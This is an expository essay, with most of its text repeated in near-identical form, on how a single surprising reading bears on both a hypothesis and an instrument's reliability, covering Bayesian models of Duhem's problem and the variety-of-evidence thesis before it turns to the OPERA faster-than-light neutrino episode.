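# When the measuring instrument is in doubt: how far to trust the result, and whether to publish, withhold or retest

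## How one reading bears on both the quantity and the instrument

When a reading is far from what anyone expected, the quantity may really have that value or the instrument may be faulty. Researchers then have to decide whether to publish the reading, withhold it or measure again. One well-developed approach to this decision uses Bayesian probability. It treats the quantity's true value and the instrument's condition as two unknowns, and uses a single reading to update the estimate of each.

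Suppose a man's bathroom scale reads five kilograms more than it did yesterday. People do not gain five kilograms overnight, so he suspects the scale, though it has given him no trouble for years and he ate a large dinner. He can step off and on again, borrow a neighbour's scale, or put a ten-kilogram dumbbell on his own scale and check the reading. All three tests are reasonable, but he can learn much more from some than from others.

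A reading is the number on the display, and the instrument (or apparatus) is whatever turns the thing measured into a reading. In a laboratory, the instrument includes the detector, the software and the rules of analysis. An instrument's reliability is the probability that it is working as intended. As with any other unknown, data can change our estimate of it. When a man gets an odd reading from his scale, the reading is evidence about both his weight and the scale's reliability.

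Random error scatters readings around the true value, and averaging many readings reduces it. Systematic error shifts readings the same way each time. A scale on thick carpet, for example, may read light every morning, and averaging a hundred of those readings won't reduce the error. Detecting systematic error requires a check from outside the instrument. Calibration provides one by using inputs whose true values are already known, such as the dumbbell. The neighbour's scale provides another if it is independent, meaning that any faults it has don't share a cause with those of the first scale.

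The probability that a person gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. What carries one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A claim with a probability of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 turns those odds into 19 to 99, which is a probability of about 0.16. So strong evidence can still leave a claim probably false if its initial probability was low enough.

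### Duhem's problem

The philosophical form of the worry goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, finds it in an essay of 1894, some twelve years before Duhem's main book on method, and considers it truly new at that date. A physicist who tests a hypothesis derives a prediction from it, but the derivation also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the mercury in the thermometer expands evenly or that the clocks at the two ends of the apparatus agree. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone can't show which. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) separates two claims in Duhem's text: that "the physicist can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test", only a group of them, and that a failed experiment leaves open which member of the group needs changing.

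A successful prediction is as ambiguous as a failed one. A positive report, meaning a reading in favour of the hypothesis, may come from a true hypothesis and a sound instrument, or from a fault that would have produced it whether or not the hypothesis was true. In neither case can deductive logic identify the source of the result. Probability can help because the hypothesis and the assumptions tested with it are rarely equally credible to begin with, and that difference can indicate which is more likely to be wrong.

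### One reading and two unknowns

Later work on the question starts from a model in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (2002). A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences, with a probability attached at every step. This one has four yes-or-no variables. The hypothesis influences whether a testable consequence holds, and that consequence and the instrument's reliability both influence the instrument's report. No arrow joins the hypothesis to the instrument's reliability, so before any report comes in, learning that the instrument is reliable would not change the probability of the hypothesis.

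The hypothesis has prior probability h, and the instrument is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument always gives a positive report when the consequence holds and a negative report when it does not. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the consequence holds. In the general version, the consequence has probability p if the hypothesis is true and a smaller probability q if it is false. The simplest version sets p to 1 and q to 0, so the consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis is true. Everything below uses the simplest version except where p and q appear.

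A positive report can then come about in three ways:

- the hypothesis is true and the instrument reliable, with probability hr;
- the hypothesis is true, the instrument is unreliable, and the report is positive by luck, with probability h(1 − r)a;
- the hypothesis is false, the instrument is unreliable, and the report is positive by luck, with probability (1 − h)(1 − r)a.

A reliable instrument never gives a positive report on a false hypothesis, so there is no fourth way. The three add up to hr + (1 − r)a. Dividing the cases in which the hypothesis is true by that total, and then the case in which the instrument is reliable, gives the two posteriors:

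P(hypothesis | positive) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

P(reliable | positive) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

This example uses 10,000 situations, each with a long-shot hypothesis (h = 0.01) and a well-regarded instrument (r = 0.9). If the instrument is broken, it gives a positive report half the time (a = 0.5).

| | Instrument reliable | Instrument unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 90 positive reports in 90 cases | 5 in 10 |
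| Hypothesis false | 0 in 8,910 | 495 in 990 |

The hypothesis is true in 95 of the 590 positive reports, so its probability has risen from 0.01 to about 0.16. The instrument is reliable in 90 of them, so the probability that it is reliable has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.15. A researcher who was nearly sure of the apparatus should now think it is probably unreliable, and should also consider the hypothesis about sixteen times more probable than before. These conclusions are consistent, and both follow from the same reading. The two posteriors are nearly equal because the hypothesis is true in all 90 positive reports from a reliable instrument and in only five of the 500 from an unreliable one.

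A reliable instrument gives a positive report only when the hypothesis is true, so it does so with probability h. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a. The likelihood ratio for reliability is therefore h/a, and a positive report raises trust in the instrument only if h is greater than a. In the example the ratio is 0.02, which lowers the odds that the instrument is reliable from 9:1 to 0.18:1. A negative report would have raised the probability of reliability to about 0.95 and lowered that of the hypothesis to about 0.0005. When h is much smaller than a, one positive report can remove nearly all the trust built up by earlier negative ones.

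The result depends heavily on a, the chance that a broken instrument would give a positive report. If that chance were one in twenty, a single positive would raise the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.65. If it were one in a hundred, a would equal h, trust in the instrument would stay at 0.9, and the probability of the hypothesis would reach 0.90. Of the three inputs, a is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how often undiscovered faults would produce this particular result. A researcher who says that no plausible fault could mimic the signal is claiming that a is very small, and that claim can matter more than anything about the instrument's general quality.

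The positive report also makes the hypothesis and the state of the instrument depend on each other, though they were independent before. Learning that the instrument works would now make the hypothesis certain, while learning that it is broken would return the hypothesis's probability to 0.01. This is why researchers put so much of their effort after a surprising result into checking the apparatus, since facts about its cables and software are now evidence about nature.

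With this model, we can answer Duhem's question numerically. If a well-established theory, with a prior of 0.99, fails a test on the same instrument, the theory's probability falls only to about 0.84, while the probability that the instrument is reliable falls from 0.9 to 0.15. If the instrument's prior reliability were 0.999 instead, the same failure would lower the theory's probability to about 0.05 and the instrument's only to 0.95. How much a failed test counts against the theory or the instrument therefore depends on the prior confidence in each.

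Trust in an instrument usually rests on a theory of how it works, and that theory may be related to the hypothesis under test. Bovens and Hartmann point out that Bayesian treatments of Duhem's problem typically assume the two are independent, which simplifies the calculation but leaves out the interconnection that motivated Duhem. In their model, the instrument is reliable exactly when its theory is true, and the theory is more probable if the hypothesis is true. The effect of this link depends on the prior probability of the hypothesis. Suppose the instrument's theory has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report with probability a = 0.5. If the hypothesis starts at 0.5, a positive report raises it to about 0.69, compared with 0.75 for an instrument that is equally reliable overall but rests on an unrelated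 theory. If the hypothesis starts at 0.1, the report raises it to 0.20 with the related theory and 0.16 with the unrelated one. The link therefore makes a positive report weaker evidence for hypotheses that people already believe, but stronger evidence for some that they don't.

### A second positive, from the same instrument or another

Suppose the researchers testing the long shot, now at 0.16, run the same instrument again and get a second positive. A reliable instrument was certain to repeat its reading and a broken one had only an even chance of doing so, so half of the broken-instrument cases drop out. The probability of the hypothesis rises to about 0.27, and the probability that the instrument is reliable recovers a little, to about 0.26. A third positive raises the hypothesis to 0.42, and ten positives in a row raise it to 0.99. A single negative among them would return the hypothesis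 to 0.01, because in this model a reliable instrument never contradicts itself, so the researchers would know that their instrument's readings were random.

A second positive from an independent instrument of the same quality raises the probability of the hypothesis far more than a second positive from the same instrument. Each instrument contributes a likelihood ratio of 19, which multiply to 361 and raise the probability to about 0.785. The probability that each instrument is reliable also recovers, to about 0.74. For both reports to mislead, two separate instruments have to be broken and both have to give a positive by chance, whereas with one instrument a single breakdown was enough. The man who suspects his scale should therefore try a neighbor's before using his own again.

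That fits a piece of scientific common sense that philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showed that the thesis does not hold without exception. For some values of a and r, two positives from one instrument confirm the hypothesis more than a positive from each of two. In the simplest version of the model the proof is short. The likelihood ratio of two positives is

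one instrument: 1 + r / ((1 − r)a²)

two instruments: [1 + r / ((1 − r)a)]²

The second minus the first has the same sign as 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r), so one instrument does better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 1/2. This condition does not depend on the prior h or, as Bovens and Hartmann prove, on p or q.

In their own illustration, a and r are both 0.2, the hypothesis starts at even odds, and the consequence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positives from a single instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, against 0.77 for one positive from each of two instruments. The single instrument does better because a repeated positive bears both on the hypothesis and on whether the instrument is working or giving random results. If broken instruments seldom give positives, two in a row are hard to explain unless the instrument works,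 and trust that starts low has more room to rise. With two instruments, each gives only one report, so neither can gain trust through repeated positives.

Both (1 − a) and (1 − r) are less than one, so their product can exceed a half only if each of them does. A researcher who thinks the instrument more likely to work than not is therefore outside the region. In the running example the product is 0.05. The exceptions are instruments that people distrust from the outset and whose faults rarely look like success, such as some first-generation detectors. Even there, an advantage of 0.03, as in the worked case, would persuade few laboratories to turn down a second instrument.

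A stranger result from the same paper is that a second positive report can lower the probability of the hypothesis when the same instrument is used to test a different consequence of it. This happens when pqr + a(1 − r)(p + q − a) is negative, which requires a to be larger than p + q. In such cases, the instrument gives a positive report for nearly everything when broken, and the consequences are improbable even if the hypothesis is true. The second positive report mostly adds to the suspicion that the instrument would give one whatever it tested, and this loss of trust outweighs the support for the hypothesis.

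### Faults that do not behave like coins

The obvious objection is that real instruments are neither perfect nor random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, illustrates the point about randomness with an example. An economist finds a correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment across countries and takes it as evidence that the first causes the second. This may be poor evidence, because a third factor drives both. The economist then runs the same command on the same data again. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable procedure might well return the opposite sign the second time, so agreement between the two runs is reassuring. In reality, the computer returns the same number whether or not the procedure is reliable, so the agreement is no reassurance. The faults that scientists worry about are mostly systematic errors like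 this one, which recur when the procedure is repeated.

Claveau therefore changed only how the unreliable instrument behaves. In his model it is stuck, giving either always positive readings (with probability a) or always negative ones. One positive reading still brings the probability of the long shot to 0.16, and one positive from each of two independent instruments still brings it to 0.785. But a second positive from the same instrument adds no support, because after the first positive the instrument must be either reliable or stuck on positive, and it would repeat the result either way. The probability stays at 0.16 however many times the same instrument reads positive. Two independent instruments therefore give stronger support than one for every value of a and r, so the variety-of-evidence thesis holds in this comparison, though Claveau found new exceptions among instruments that share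 only some of their faults.

The two pictures of failure also have different implications for calibration. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of archaeologists testing a dating technique on artefacts with the dates chiselled into them. If broken instruments behave like coins, two such checks on inputs whose right answer is positive have the same value as two more positive readings of the unknown. In the running example, either pair would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.16 to 0.42. If broken instruments are stuck on one answer, checks of that kind add no information after a first positive reading, because an instrument stuck on positive passes them all. A check on an input whose right answer is negative does help. One correct negative rules out a stuck instrument, and with it every way the first reading could have been positive if the hypothesis were false. The choice of test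 input can therefore matter more than the number of tests, and it depends on the suspected fault. For some instruments, no suitable input is available.

Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, drop the other idealisation, that the reliable instrument is perfect. Their reliable instrument makes ordinary mistakes, like a well-run medical trial that sometimes gets a false positive and sometimes misses a real effect. Their unreliable one leans towards positive reports but still responds to the truth, like a trial whose sponsor wants a particular answer. Repeating a test with one instrument can again give stronger support than using two. Whether it does depends on which kind of instrument has the higher likelihood ratio, not on how likely the bias is. Suppose a sound trial detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5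 per cent of the time, for a ratio of 16, and suppose a biased trial never misses a real effect. Repeating with one source is then better only if the biased trial's false-positive rate is below 6.25 per cent. But a biased trial with a rate that low is more informative than the sound one, so it is hard to call it unreliable. This makes the exception seem less threatening than it first sounds.

In the same article, Osimani and Landes describe Erik Olsson's 2011 model, in which a source's reliability can fall anywhere on a scale from always right, through random, to always wrong. Each report shifts the probabilities across the whole scale.

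The same algebra applies to all four models. Whether the hypothesis is true or false, the chance of a positive result depends on the state of the instrument. With two instruments, the probability of two positives is the square of the average chance across states. With one instrument used twice, it is the average of the squared chances, which is larger whenever the chances differ between states. This increase occurs both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Two positives from one instrument support the hypothesis more strongly than two positives from separate instruments if the proportional increase is larger when the hypothesis is true, and less strongly if it is larger when the hypothesis is false.

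We can compare the models fairly by tuning them so that the first positive has a likelihood ratio of 19 in each. For Osimani and Landes's model, we can assume that nine instruments in ten are sound, with a detection rate of 94.4 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and that the tenth is biased, with rates of 100 and 41 per cent respectively. For Olsson's, we can assume that accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 1, a smooth curve that rises towards perfect accuracy and averages 0.95. In every row of the table, the long shot then has a probability of 0.16 after one positive.

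| Model | Working instrument | Failing instrument | Hypothesis after a second positive from the same instrument | Can one instrument confirm more than two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bovens and Hartmann | Always right | A coin, tossed afresh each time | 0.27 | Yes, if (1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2 |
| Claveau | Always right | Stuck on one answer | 0.16 | No |
| Osimani and Landes | Usually right | Leans towards positives | 0.35 | Yes, if the failing kind has the higher likelihood ratio |
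| Olsson | Any accuracy from always right to always wrong | No separate failing state | 0.66 | No, as long as average accuracy is above one half |

The same two readings give the hypothesis a probability anywhere from 0.16 to 0.66, depending only on how we assume the instrument fails. The first positive reading lowers the instrument's expected accuracy on its next reading from 0.95 to about 0.58 in Bovens and Hartmann's model, but only to 0.91 in Olsson's. Two researchers who agree on how often the instrument has been right in the past can therefore disagree sharply about a surprising reading. One who fears a rare total breakdown will suspect that it has happened, while one who expects ordinary errors will treat the reading as another of them.

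A positive from a second, independent instrument leads to 0.785 in all four rows. Independent instruments are therefore useful even when nobody knows how the first one fails, which is usually the case. I think this is the best argument for them, better than any general thesis about variety.

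## How one reading bears on both the quantity and the instrument

When an instrument gives a reading far from what anyone expected, the quantity may really have that value or the instrument may have gone wrong. The people who have the reading must decide whether to publish it, withhold it or measure again. That decision draws on both the philosophy of science and statistics. One well-developed approach uses Bayesian probability to treat the state of the world and the state of the instrument as two unknowns, and to work out how a single piece of evidence should change the estimate of each.

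Suppose a man's bathroom scale reads five kilograms higher than yesterday. People do not gain five kilograms overnight, so he suspects the scale, though he has used it for years without trouble and he ate a large dinner. He can step off and on again, borrow a neighbour's scale, or weigh a ten-kilogram dumbbell. All of these are reasonable, but he can learn much more from some than from others.

A reading is the number on the display, and the instrument (or apparatus) is whatever turns the thing measured into a reading. In a laboratory, the instrument includes the detector, the software and the rules of analysis. An instrument's reliability is the probability that it is working as intended. Data can raise or lower this probability, as with any other unknown, so when a man weighs himself and gets an odd reading, it is evidence about both his weight and his scale.

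Random error scatters readings above and below the true value, and averaging many readings shrinks it. Systematic error shifts every reading the same way. A scale on thick carpet may read light every morning, and averaging a hundred mornings' readings won't reduce the error. Detecting systematic error requires a check from outside the instrument. One such check is calibration, which tests the instrument on inputs whose true values are already known, such as the dumbbell. The neighbour's scale is another if it is an independent instrument, meaning that any faults it has don't share a cause with the first scale's.

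The probability that a person gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. What carries one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A claim with a probability of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 turns those odds into 19 to 99, which is a probability of about 0.16. So strong evidence can still leave a claim probably false if the claim's initial probability was low enough.

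### Duhem's problem

The philosophical form of the worry goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, finds it in an essay of 1894, some twelve years before Duhem's main book on method, and considers it new at that date. To test a hypothesis, a physicist derives a prediction from it and from auxiliary assumptions, such as that the mercury in the thermometer expands evenly or that the lens has no flaw. If the prediction fails, at least one of these must be false. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) separates two claims in Duhem's text. One is that "the physicist can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test", only a group of them. The other is that a failed experiment does not show which member of the group needs changing.

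A successful prediction is ambiguous in the same way. A positive report, meaning a reading in favour of the hypothesis, may come from a true hypothesis and a sound instrument, or from a fault that would have produced it whether or not the hypothesis was true. Deductive logic alone cannot settle which explanation is right, whether the prediction succeeds or fails. Probability can help because the claims in the bundle are rarely equally credible to begin with, and we can use that difference to judge which is more likely to be wrong.

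### One reading and two unknowns

Later work in this line starts from a model in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002). A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences, with a probability attached at every step. This model has four yes-or-no variables: whether the hypothesis is true, whether a testable consequence of it holds, whether the instrument is reliable, and what the instrument reports. The hypothesis influences the consequence, and the consequence and the instrument's reliability both influence the report. No arrow joins the hypothesis to the instrument's reliability, so before any report comes in, learning that the instrument is reliable would not change the probability of the hypothesis.

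The hypothesis has prior probability h, and the instrument is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument gives a positive report when the consequence holds and a negative report when it does not. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the consequence holds. In the general version, the consequence has probability p if the hypothesis is true and a smaller probability q if it is false. The simplest version sets p to 1 and q to 0, so the consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis is true, and the formulas are short enough to derive by hand.

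A positive report can come about in three ways:

- the hypothesis is true and the instrument reliable, with probability hr;
- the hypothesis is true, the instrument is unreliable, and the report is positive by luck, with probability h(1 − r)a;
- the hypothesis is false, the instrument is unreliable, and the report is positive by luck, with probability (1 − h)(1 − r)a.

A reliable instrument never gives a positive report on a false hypothesis, so there is no fourth way. The three add up to hr + (1 − r)a. Dividing the cases in which the hypothesis is true by that total, and then the case in which the instrument is reliable, gives the two posteriors:

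P(hypothesis | positive) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

P(reliable | positive) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose an unlikely hypothesis has h = 0.01, a well-regarded instrument has r = 0.9, and a broken instrument gives positive reports half the time, so a = 0.5. We can imagine 10,000 such situations.

| | Instrument reliable | Instrument unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 90 positive reports in 90 cases | 5 in 10 |
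| Hypothesis false | 0 in 8,910 | 495 in 990 |

The hypothesis is true in 95 of the 590 positive reports, so its probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.16. The instrument is reliable in 90 of them, so the probability that it is reliable falls from 0.9 to about 0.15. A researcher who was nearly sure of the instrument before the reading should now think it is probably broken, and should also consider the hypothesis about sixteen times as probable as before. These two changes are consistent. The two posteriors are nearly equal because the hypothesis is true in all 90 positive reports from a reliable instrument and in only five from an unreliable one, which were correct by chance.

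A reliable instrument gives a positive report only when the hypothesis is true, so it does so with probability h. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a. The likelihood ratio for reliability is therefore h/a, and a positive report raises trust in the instrument only if h is greater than a. In the example the ratio is 0.02, which lowers the odds that the instrument is reliable from 9:1 to 0.18:1. A negative report would have raised the probability that the instrument is reliable to about 0.95 and lowered the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.0005. The first positive report can therefore remove nearly all the trust that an instrument has slowly gained from a series of negative ones.

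The result depends heavily on a, the probability that a broken instrument would give a positive report. If a were one in twenty, a single positive would raise the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.65. If a were one in a hundred, it would equal h, so trust in the instrument would stay at 0.9 and the probability of the hypothesis would rise to 0.90. Of the three inputs, a is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how often undiscovered faults would produce this particular result. A researcher who says that no plausible fault could mimic the signal is claiming that a is very low, and that claim can matter more than any claim about the instrument's general quality.

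The positive report also makes the state of the instrument relevant to the hypothesis, which it wasn't before. Learning that the instrument works would now make the hypothesis certain, while learning that it is broken would return the hypothesis's probability to 0.01. This is why researchers put so much effort into checking the apparatus after a surprising result. What they learn about its cables and software is now evidence about the hypothesis.

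Duhem's question has a numerical answer in this model. If a well-established theory, with a prior of 0.99, fails a test on the same instrument, the probability that the theory is true falls only to about 0.84, while the probability that the instrument is reliable falls from 0.9 to 0.15. The instrument is therefore the more likely source of the failure. Had the instrument's prior reliability been 0.999, the same failed test would have lowered the theory's probability to about 0.05 and the instrument's only to 0.95.

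Trust in an instrument usually rests on a theory of how it works, and, as Duhem would have stressed, that theory may be closely related to the hypothesis under test. Bovens and Hartmann point out that Bayesian treatments of Duhem's problem typically assume the two are independent, which simplifies the calculation but removes the interconnection that motivated the problem. In their model, the instrument is reliable exactly when its theory is true, and the theory is more probable if the hypothesis is true. The effect depends on the hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose the instrument's theory has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that a, the chance that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report, is 0.5. A positive report then raises a hypothesis with a prior of 0.5 to about 0.69, compared with 0.75 for an instrument that is equally reliable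 overall but rests on an unrelated theory. With a prior of 0.1, the related theory gives the higher result, 0.20 compared with 0.16. The usual suspicion of circularity is therefore justified for hypotheses that people already find likely, but not for some that they find unlikely.

### A second positive, from the same instrument or another

Suppose the researchers, whose long-shot hypothesis now has a probability of 0.16, run the same instrument again and get a second positive. A reliable instrument was certain to repeat the result and a broken one had only an even chance, so half of the broken-instrument cases drop out. The probability of the hypothesis rises to about 0.27, and the probability that the instrument is reliable recovers a little, to about 0.26. A third positive raises the hypothesis to 0.42, and ten in a row raise it to 0.99. In this model a reliable instrument never gives conflicting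 reports, so a single negative among them would show that the instrument's readings were random, and the hypothesis would return to 0.01.

A second positive from an independent instrument of the same quality is much stronger evidence than a second positive from the same instrument. Each instrument contributes a likelihood ratio of 19, the two multiply to 361, and the probability of the hypothesis rises to about 0.785. The probability that each instrument is reliable also recovers, to about 0.74. For both results to mislead, both instruments have to be broken and both have to give a positive by chance, whereas with one instrument a single breakdown was enough. It is therefore better to retest with a different instrument before repeating the test on the first.

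That fits a piece of scientific common sense that philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showed that the thesis has exceptions. For some values of a and r, two positives from one instrument confirm the hypothesis more than a positive from each of two. In the simplest version of the model the proof is short. The likelihood ratio of two positives is

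one instrument: 1 + r / ((1 − r)a²)

two instruments: [1 + r / ((1 − r)a)]²

The second minus the first has the same sign as 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r), so one instrument does better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 1/2. This condition does not depend on the prior h, and Bovens and Hartmann prove that it does not depend on p or q either.

In their illustration, a and r are both 0.2, the hypothesis starts at even odds, and the consequence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positives from a single instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, against 0.77 for one positive from each of two instruments. A repeated positive supports the hypothesis and also suggests that the instrument isn't giving results at random. If broken instruments seldom give positives, two in a row are hard to explain unless the instrument works, and trust that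 starts low has a lot of room to rise. With two instruments, each gives only one report, so neither has a run of consistent results to reduce the suspicion that it is broken.

The exception is narrow. Both (1 − a) and (1 − r) are less than one, so their product can exceed a half only if both do. In the running example the product is only 0.05. The exception doesn't apply when a researcher thinks the instrument is more likely to work than not. It is limited to instruments that people distrust from the outset and whose faults rarely look like success. A first prototype might be one, but few laboratories would turn down a second instrument for an advantage of three hundredths, as in the worked case.

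The same paper also shows that a second positive report can lower the probability of the hypothesis when the second test uses the same instrument on a different consequence of the hypothesis. In the general version, this happens when pqr + a(1 − r)(p + q − a) is negative, which requires a to be larger than p + q. In such cases, the instrument gives a positive for nearly everything when broken, and the consequences are improbable even if the hypothesis is true. The second positive mostly adds to the suspicion that any input would have produced one, and this loss of trust in the instrument outweighs the support for the hypothesis.

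### Faults that do not behave like coins

An obvious objection is that real instruments are neither perfect nor random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, illustrates the point about randomness with an economist who computes the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment across countries and takes it as evidence that the first causes the second. This may be poor evidence, because some third factor drives both. The economist then runs the same command on the same data again. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable procedure might well return the opposite sign this time, so agreement between the two runs counts as reassurance. In reality the computer returns the same number, so the agreement is not reassuring. Scientists mostly worry about systematic errors like this one, which recur when the measurement is repeated.

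Claveau therefore changed one assumption, making an unreliable instrument either always positive (with probability a) or always negative. The long shot's probability still rises to 0.16 after one positive reading, and to 0.785 after one positive from each of two independent instruments. But a second positive from the same instrument now adds no support. After the first positive, the instrument must be either reliable or stuck on positive, and both kinds were certain to repeat the reading. The probability therefore stays at 0.16 however many positives follow, and two positives from independent instruments support the hypothesis more than two from the same instrument for every value of a and r. Claveau did find new exceptions among instruments that share only some of their faults, but Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traces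 these to inconsistencies in how Claveau measured the sharing.

The value of calibration also depends on how broken instruments behave. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of archaeologists testing a dating technique on artefacts with the dates chiselled into them. If broken instruments behave like coins, two successful checks on inputs whose right answer is positive are worth as much as two more positive readings of the unknown. In the running example, either would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.16 to 0.42. If broken instruments are stuck, such checks add no information after a first positive, because an instrument stuck on positive passes them all. A check on an input whose right answer is negative is informative, because one correct negative rules out a stuck instrument, the only other explanation of the first reading. The choice of test input can therefore matter more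 than the number of tests, but it depends on the suspected fault, and for some instruments no suitable input is available.

Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, drop the other idealisation, that the reliable instrument is perfect. Their reliable instrument makes ordinary mistakes, like a well-run medical trial that sometimes gives a false positive and sometimes misses a real effect. Their unreliable one leans towards positive reports but still responds somewhat to the truth, and they have in mind a trial whose sponsor wants a particular answer. One instrument can again beat two, and whether it does depends on which kind of instrument has the higher likelihood ratio, not on how likely the bias is. Suppose a sound trial detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time, for a ratio of 16, and suppose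 a biased trial never misses a real effect. Repeating with one source then wins only if the biased trial's false-positive rate is below 6.25 per cent. Below that rate, the biased trial is more informative than the sound one, so it is hard to call it unreliable.

In the same article, Osimani and Landes describe a model that Olsson proposed in 2011, in which a source's reliability can fall anywhere on a scale from always right, through random, to always wrong, instead of being simply reliable or unreliable. Each report shifts the probabilities across the whole scale.

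In all four models, the chance of a positive result depends on whether the hypothesis is true and on the state of the instrument. If we fix whether the hypothesis is true, the probability that two instruments both give positives is the square of the average chance across states. The probability that one instrument gives two positives is the average of the squared chances, which is larger whenever the chances differ between states. This excess can appear whether the hypothesis is true or false. Two positives from one instrument therefore support the hypothesis more than positives from two instruments only if the excess is proportionally larger when the hypothesis is true.

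To compare the models fairly, one can tune them so that the first positive has a likelihood ratio of 19 in each. Osimani and Landes's model gives this ratio if nine instruments in ten are sound, with a detection rate of 94.4 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and the tenth is biased, with rates of 100 and 41 per cent respectively. Olsson's gives it if accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 1, which rises towards perfect accuracy and averages 0.95. The long shot then has a probability of 0.16 after one positive in every row of the table.

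| Model | Working instrument | Failing instrument | Hypothesis after a second positive from the same instrument | Can one instrument confirm more than two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bovens and Hartmann | Always right | A coin, tossed afresh each time | 0.27 | Yes, if (1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2 |
| Claveau | Always right | Stuck on one answer | 0.16 | No |
| Osimani and Landes | Usually right | Leans towards positives | 0.35 | Yes, if the failing kind has the higher likelihood ratio |
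| Olsson | Any accuracy from always right to always wrong | No separate failing state | 0.66 | No, as long as average accuracy is above one half |

The same two readings can leave the probability of the hypothesis anywhere between 0.16 and 0.66, depending only on how the instrument is assumed to fail. After the first positive, the instrument's expected accuracy on its next reading falls from 0.95 to about 0.58 in Bovens and Hartmann's model, but only to 0.91 in Olsson's. Two people who agree on how often the instrument has been right in the past can therefore disagree sharply about a surprising reading. Someone who fears a rare total breakdown will see it as a sign of one, while someone who expects occasional errors will see it as another error.

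A positive from a second, independent instrument leads to 0.785 in all four rows, so its value does not depend on knowing how the first instrument fails, which is usually unknown. That is probably a better argument for independent instruments than any general thesis about variety.

Some kinds of failure fit none of these models well. A scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is still useful to anyone who knows about the error. Claveau sets such miscalibrated instruments aside because in his model, as in Bovens and Hartmann's, a report from an instrument known to be unreliable carries no information. A thermometer in direct sun accurately measures something other than the air temperature, and Bovens and Hartmann concede that their independence assumptions need loosening for such instruments. Most measurements also give a number with a margin of error instead of a yes or no, and combining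 many of them, as astronomers do for the expansion rate of the universe, requires a model with more unknowns.

*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, considers instruments that may be stuck and hypotheses with several testable consequences. It finds that varied evidence can confirm a hypothesis less than uniform evidence does, even when the instruments are probably sound. With h still at 0.01, r at 0.9 and a at 0.5, suppose each of two consequences has an even chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and no chance if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.09. A positive report on the second consequence from the same instrument lowers it to about 0.05, because a true hypothesis would produce both consequences only a quarter of the time, while an instrument stuck on positive would always report both. Claveau and Grenier conclude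 that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

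## Faster-than-light neutrinos, published before the fault was found

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a group of about 160 physicists, announced that neutrinos had travelled from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to central Italy slightly faster than light. Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that pass easily through rock. Under special relativity they cannot travel faster than light, so either the theory was wrong or the apparatus had a fault. The collaboration looked for a fault, found none, and published the result. Within five months its own members had traced the effect to a badly connected optical fibre and a clock that ran fast.

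### How OPERA timed the neutrinos

OPERA's detector stood 730 km from CERN, in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain. It was built mainly to detect neutrinos changing from one type into another. According to Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011), the researchers realised they could also measure speed after MINOS, an American experiment, recorded early neutrino arrivals in 2007. The excess speed in the MINOS result was less than twice the measurement's error, so it could easily have been chance.

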